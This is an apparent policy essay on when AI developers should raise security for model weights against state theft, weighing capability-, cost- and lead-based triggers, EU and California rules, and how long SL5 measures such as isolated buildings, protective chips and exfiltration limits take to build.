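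Mythos Preview is an approximate example of a strong cyber model without weapons capability, since it saves experts in weapons-relevant fields some time. But it was far more impressive at hacking. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that it found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited its release for that reason. By mid-July, the company still had not concluded that any of its models could replace scarce weapons specialists, the threshold at which it recommends SL4. For at least three months, then, a state could have stolen a very useful hacking tool while the weapons trigger did not call for protection against states.

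According to Digital Watch, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If weapons capability develops the same way, most frontier models will get better at everything at once, and each developer's models will pass through a stage where they have high strategic value but no weapons capability. The longer that stage lasts, the later protection will start if it is triggered by weapons capability.

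In 2025 the Arc Institute, a US research organisation, published the weights of Evo 2, a specialised biology model with 40 billion parameters, trained on DNA. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data because of the risk of misuse. A company could train a similar model on those genomes and keep it private. That model might help a weapons program, but it couldn't write software, analyse intelligence or do AI research.

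Such a model probably doesn't need full protection against a top-priority operation. States that can mount one have little reason to use it to steal a narrow tool, unless the tool would fill a specific gap in a biological program. The more likely thieves are terrorists or a state with weaker hackers, so SL3 or SL4 may be enough. This is also the only case in which weapons uplift is clearly the motive, because the model has hardly any other use to a thief.

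### Research automation and cyber capability

The best-supported alternative is to require protection against state theft when a model can automate AI research. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) name a developer approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case. They expect such a developer to get a growing share of a model's value from using it internally rather than selling access to it. They also think states would have strong incentives to acquire the capability or deny it to rivals.

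There is also a practical argument for this trigger. The protected network in the draft has no connection to the outside world, so a developer couldn't sell access to a model from inside it. The developer would have to take a commercial model off the market, but would face only some inconvenience with a model used in its own laboratory.

The weakness of using research automation as a trigger is that it is gradual and hard to measure. Anthropic's threshold can be met if the pace of progress doubles, or if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A developer progressing only 50% faster than usual could multiply its effective compute by 27 in a year instead of 9 without reaching the doubled pace. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) similarly criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the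 possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements, may be sensible.

The trigger also has to cover models that nobody outside the company can use. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff were heavily using an unreleased model for coding and data generation, and that the company had no plans to release it. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that model.

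A trigger based on cyber capabilities would fit the evidence about thieves better than any other, since hacking groups would carry out the theft and are among the most likely users of the stolen model. Testers can also measure hacking skill more directly than research skill, by counting how many simulated networks a model breaks into. Developers already act on cyber capabilities. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists, points out that although Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, hacking drove more of the changes in Anthropic's risk report than anything else, including changes to the appendix on securing weights.

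But a thief may need a stolen model least for hacking. Fortune (2026) cites researchers who think smaller, cheaper open models can already do much of what Mythos can. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reports that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) matches the latest American ones at finding security bugs, though it lags at other tasks. Finding bugs is only part of breaking into a well-defended network, and open models did much worse than the best closed ones on the hardest tests. A cyber trigger would therefore have to be based on what a model can do against hardened targets that open models can't break into.

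The rule would also apply immediately, because the strongest models on sale would probably meet any reasonable cyber threshold. It would then require a level of security that no developer has, for widely used products. That difficulty isn't a reason to think the rule is wrong, but companies tend to rewrite rules they can't follow, as Anthropic did in February.

### Lead, cost and rank

Some triggers don't require testing for a dangerous ability, such as the model's lead over the best open-weight model. If anyone can download an equally good model, a state gains almost nothing by stealing the weights and the theft adds almost no harm, so both *p* and *u* should be low. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead over Chinese models at six to nine months and argued that even a lead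 that short matters for security when it is in cyber capability.

Such a lead is hard to measure. In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cited a ranking in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and cost about a fifth as much to run. The Zhipu example suggests that a model can match the frontier on one skill and be months behind on others, so a single figure could hide the size of the lead in the skill a thief wants. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good models they haven't published. A state with access to those models would have less to gain from theft than the public lead suggests.

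CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. That is useful for defending a network against those systems. For theft, the difference between the stolen model and the thief's alternatives matters more, but even a short lead can be dangerous if the extra capability is harmful enough. For example, a state that had the only model able to design a new pathogen for just two months would be a greater danger than one that had the best translation model for two years.

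A company knows a model's development cost before training starts, so it has time to prepare, and an auditor can check the figure. But cost is a poor proxy for ability, and it gets worse every year. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.8 a year, as Anthropic estimated for the years up to 2024, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $4.6 million to match in three years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was set to cover. It would also include expensive models that turned out too weak for a state to want to steal.

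A developer could instead protect its best model because it is among the best in the world. This approach covers abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and it comes closest to how a thief would probably choose a target. Anthropic recently did something similar when it decided to require a higher security standard for its next generation of models. In the passage announcing this, Amodei doesn't tie the decision to any particular ability.

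However, a rule based on frontier status sets no minimum level of capability. Applied strictly, it would have required protecting GPT-2 from the world's best spies in 2019. The rule also works badly if only one company follows it. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if the best model is too well guarded, a thief can steal the second best from a competitor and lose little.

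### The strongest plausible thief

Anthropic also recommends matching security to the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. That standard determines how much protection a model needs once it has crossed a threshold, and it avoids spending heavily on defenses against spies who would not try to steal it.

China can mount a top-priority operation against any company, but it can mount only a few. Whether it would plausibly use one on a particular model depends on how much it wants that model. A developer that calibrates protection to plausible attacks therefore has to estimate that motive, which it can't do from weapons capability alone.

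Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models that can automate AI research, while Thiergart and colleagues have the same kind of model in mind for SL5. SL4 is only meant to stop a standard operation. If a model could automate AI research, and if that is worth as much to a rival as the estimates of strategic value suggest, its developer should prepare for more than a standard operation. SL5 therefore looks right for such a model, although no developer can reach it yet.

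### Whether economic loss belongs in a safety policy

Anthropic's policy is about catastrophes, and a critic could reasonably object that losing an economic lead isn't one. On this view, trade secrets are for shareholders to worry about, national advantage is for governments to worry about, and a safety policy that tries to cover both will lose its focus.

The objection is right about *d* but not about *p*. None of the harm in the example above was economic. The state's interest in AI research only affected how likely it was to steal the model, so a developer that ignored this interest would underestimate the risk. Similarly, pharmacies lock up opioids partly because their resale value attracts thieves, even if the pharmacy's lost revenue is not a public health problem.

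One can also argue that a lead has safety value in itself, because it gives the leader time to slow down. Amodei describes a six-week delay as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A theft could erase that lead at once. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so probably requires an international agreement. If Lifland is right, protecting the lead adds only a little safety. The argument also assumes that the leader would use its lead to be cautious rather than to get further ahead, and officials in Beijing have no particular reason to believe that it would.

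The objection is stronger on the question of who should pay. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 and points to AI's growing role in America's economy, defence and infrastructure. If those are the interests at stake, it is odd to expect a company to protect them out of its safety budget. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, attributes slow progress partly to an incentive problem. A company that pays for SL5 bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others.

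### What US and EU rules require

Legislators have mostly used the amount of computation in training as the trigger, which is closely related to development cost. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't specify which attackers that protection has to stop.

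The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is more specific. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers without state backing, and any others the company expects. The company judges whether to expect a foreign intelligence service. The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is freely available for download, which is a simple version of the lead-based trigger.

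The main US rule is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes and transfers. The law sets no minimum level of security. Companies must also report serious incidents to California, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so they might never have to report a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service.

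No federal law sets a security level for model weights. A January 2025 export rule would have restricted transfers of the most advanced closed weights to other countries, but the Commerce Department abandoned it that May. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a law requiring frontier developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Amodei's November essay lists five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and pacing. None is specifically about theft, though a risk assessment could cover it.

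The legal triggers take effect well before a model can do anything that would interest a weapons laboratory, but a company could probably meet all the resulting requirements at SL3.

### How long the protection takes

RAND warned in 2024 that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would require companies to invest well beyond what they were on course to, "starting today". Two and a half years later, the two leading American developers were reportedly still at or just below SL3. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that what developers spend on cybersecurity does not match how they talk about risk. Anthropic's August risk report stated that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, was secure against state attackers who use previously unknown flaws.

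AI companies are trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. But in September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with Claude's help. The break-in is weak evidence of how well OpenAI guards its most sensitive systems, since intruders can get into a company without reaching the weights. It is still discouraging, because OpenAI may have to keep out a thousand specialists.

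The SL5 draft explains why money alone can't close the gap quickly. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that began work in March 2025 with security engineers from several AI companies. They concentrated on the measures that take longest:

- Buildings that follow US government rules for rooms holding top-secret intelligence, with continuous walls, no windows in most cases, and shielding against electronic eavesdropping.
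- AI chips that protect the weights even if someone has compromised the computer around them. Chipmakers need years to add such features, and a developer that hasn't influenced the design early on can't do so later.
- Staff whom the company has vetted in depth, with at least two present whenever anyone works unescorted in a protected area. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private vetting is good enough, and think the government may have to help.

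The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying a 2.8-terabyte model would take 32 days, which would give defenders a chance to notice. Copying a biology model the size of Evo 2 would take only about 11 hours, so the limit protects large general models much better than small specialised ones.

The same limit shows how much SL5 could restrict developers. They sometimes train one model across several data centres, which must exchange huge amounts of data. The draft requires any data above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible and list it as an open question.

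They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and wrote in March 2026 that this "requires starting now", so an unprepared developer would need roughly two to three years. They also want a developer that has done the groundwork to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei added that no incident had prompted this. Six weeks is about a quarter of the time that even a prepared developer would need to switch to SL5. The delay allows time for useful improvements and shows that a company will give up some speed for security, but it is too short to construct a new building or produce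 a new chip.

### Preparing first and isolating later

If protection takes two to three years to put in place, a developer that waits until a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold will leave that model exposed for most of its useful life. The developer has to start earlier, based on forecasts, and some of those forecasts will be wrong.

How sure the developer needs to be that the work is due depends on how much it would lose by starting too early or too late. In the earlier example, security prevents 8.16 points of harm a year and costs 5, so starting the groundwork a year too late loses 3.16 points. Suppose that starting a year too early wastes half a point. The developer should then start as soon as it sees about a 14% chance that the work is already due (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 3.16) ≈ 0.14), rather than wait for the near certainty of a test showing that the model is dangerous.

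This argument applies to the groundwork but not to the most burdensome measures. Ordering chips with better protection is a small burden compared with cutting a whole research network off from the internet, which would slow down all research, including safety research. It therefore makes sense to use separate triggers. Frontier status is a good enough reason to start the groundwork, because the developer needs no test to apply it and a false alarm does fairly little harm. The developer should wait to impose full isolation until it expects a model to be able to automate AI research or replace scarce weapons specialists. Research automation will probably come first. In its November securities filing, Anthropic counted its research threshold as met because of the progress it expected, not because its current models could already automate the work. By July, it had not reached even that kind of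 conclusion about novel weapons.

Cyber capability fits best somewhere in between. Isolating a model that is on sale would be very expensive, and by then defenders have it too. Isolation costs less before release, when the developer isn't yet earning anything from the model, and that is also when a state hacking unit would gain the most from having it. A developer could keep a strong cyber model under something close to SL4 until release, then relax some of the restrictions.

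A weakness of the scheme is that it burdens the leading companies most. If only one of them does the groundwork, it loses time and money, and the thief steals from another company instead. Governments could fix this by requiring the groundwork of every developer that trains models with more than a set amount of computing power. The EU and California already use such thresholds to decide which developers their rules cover.
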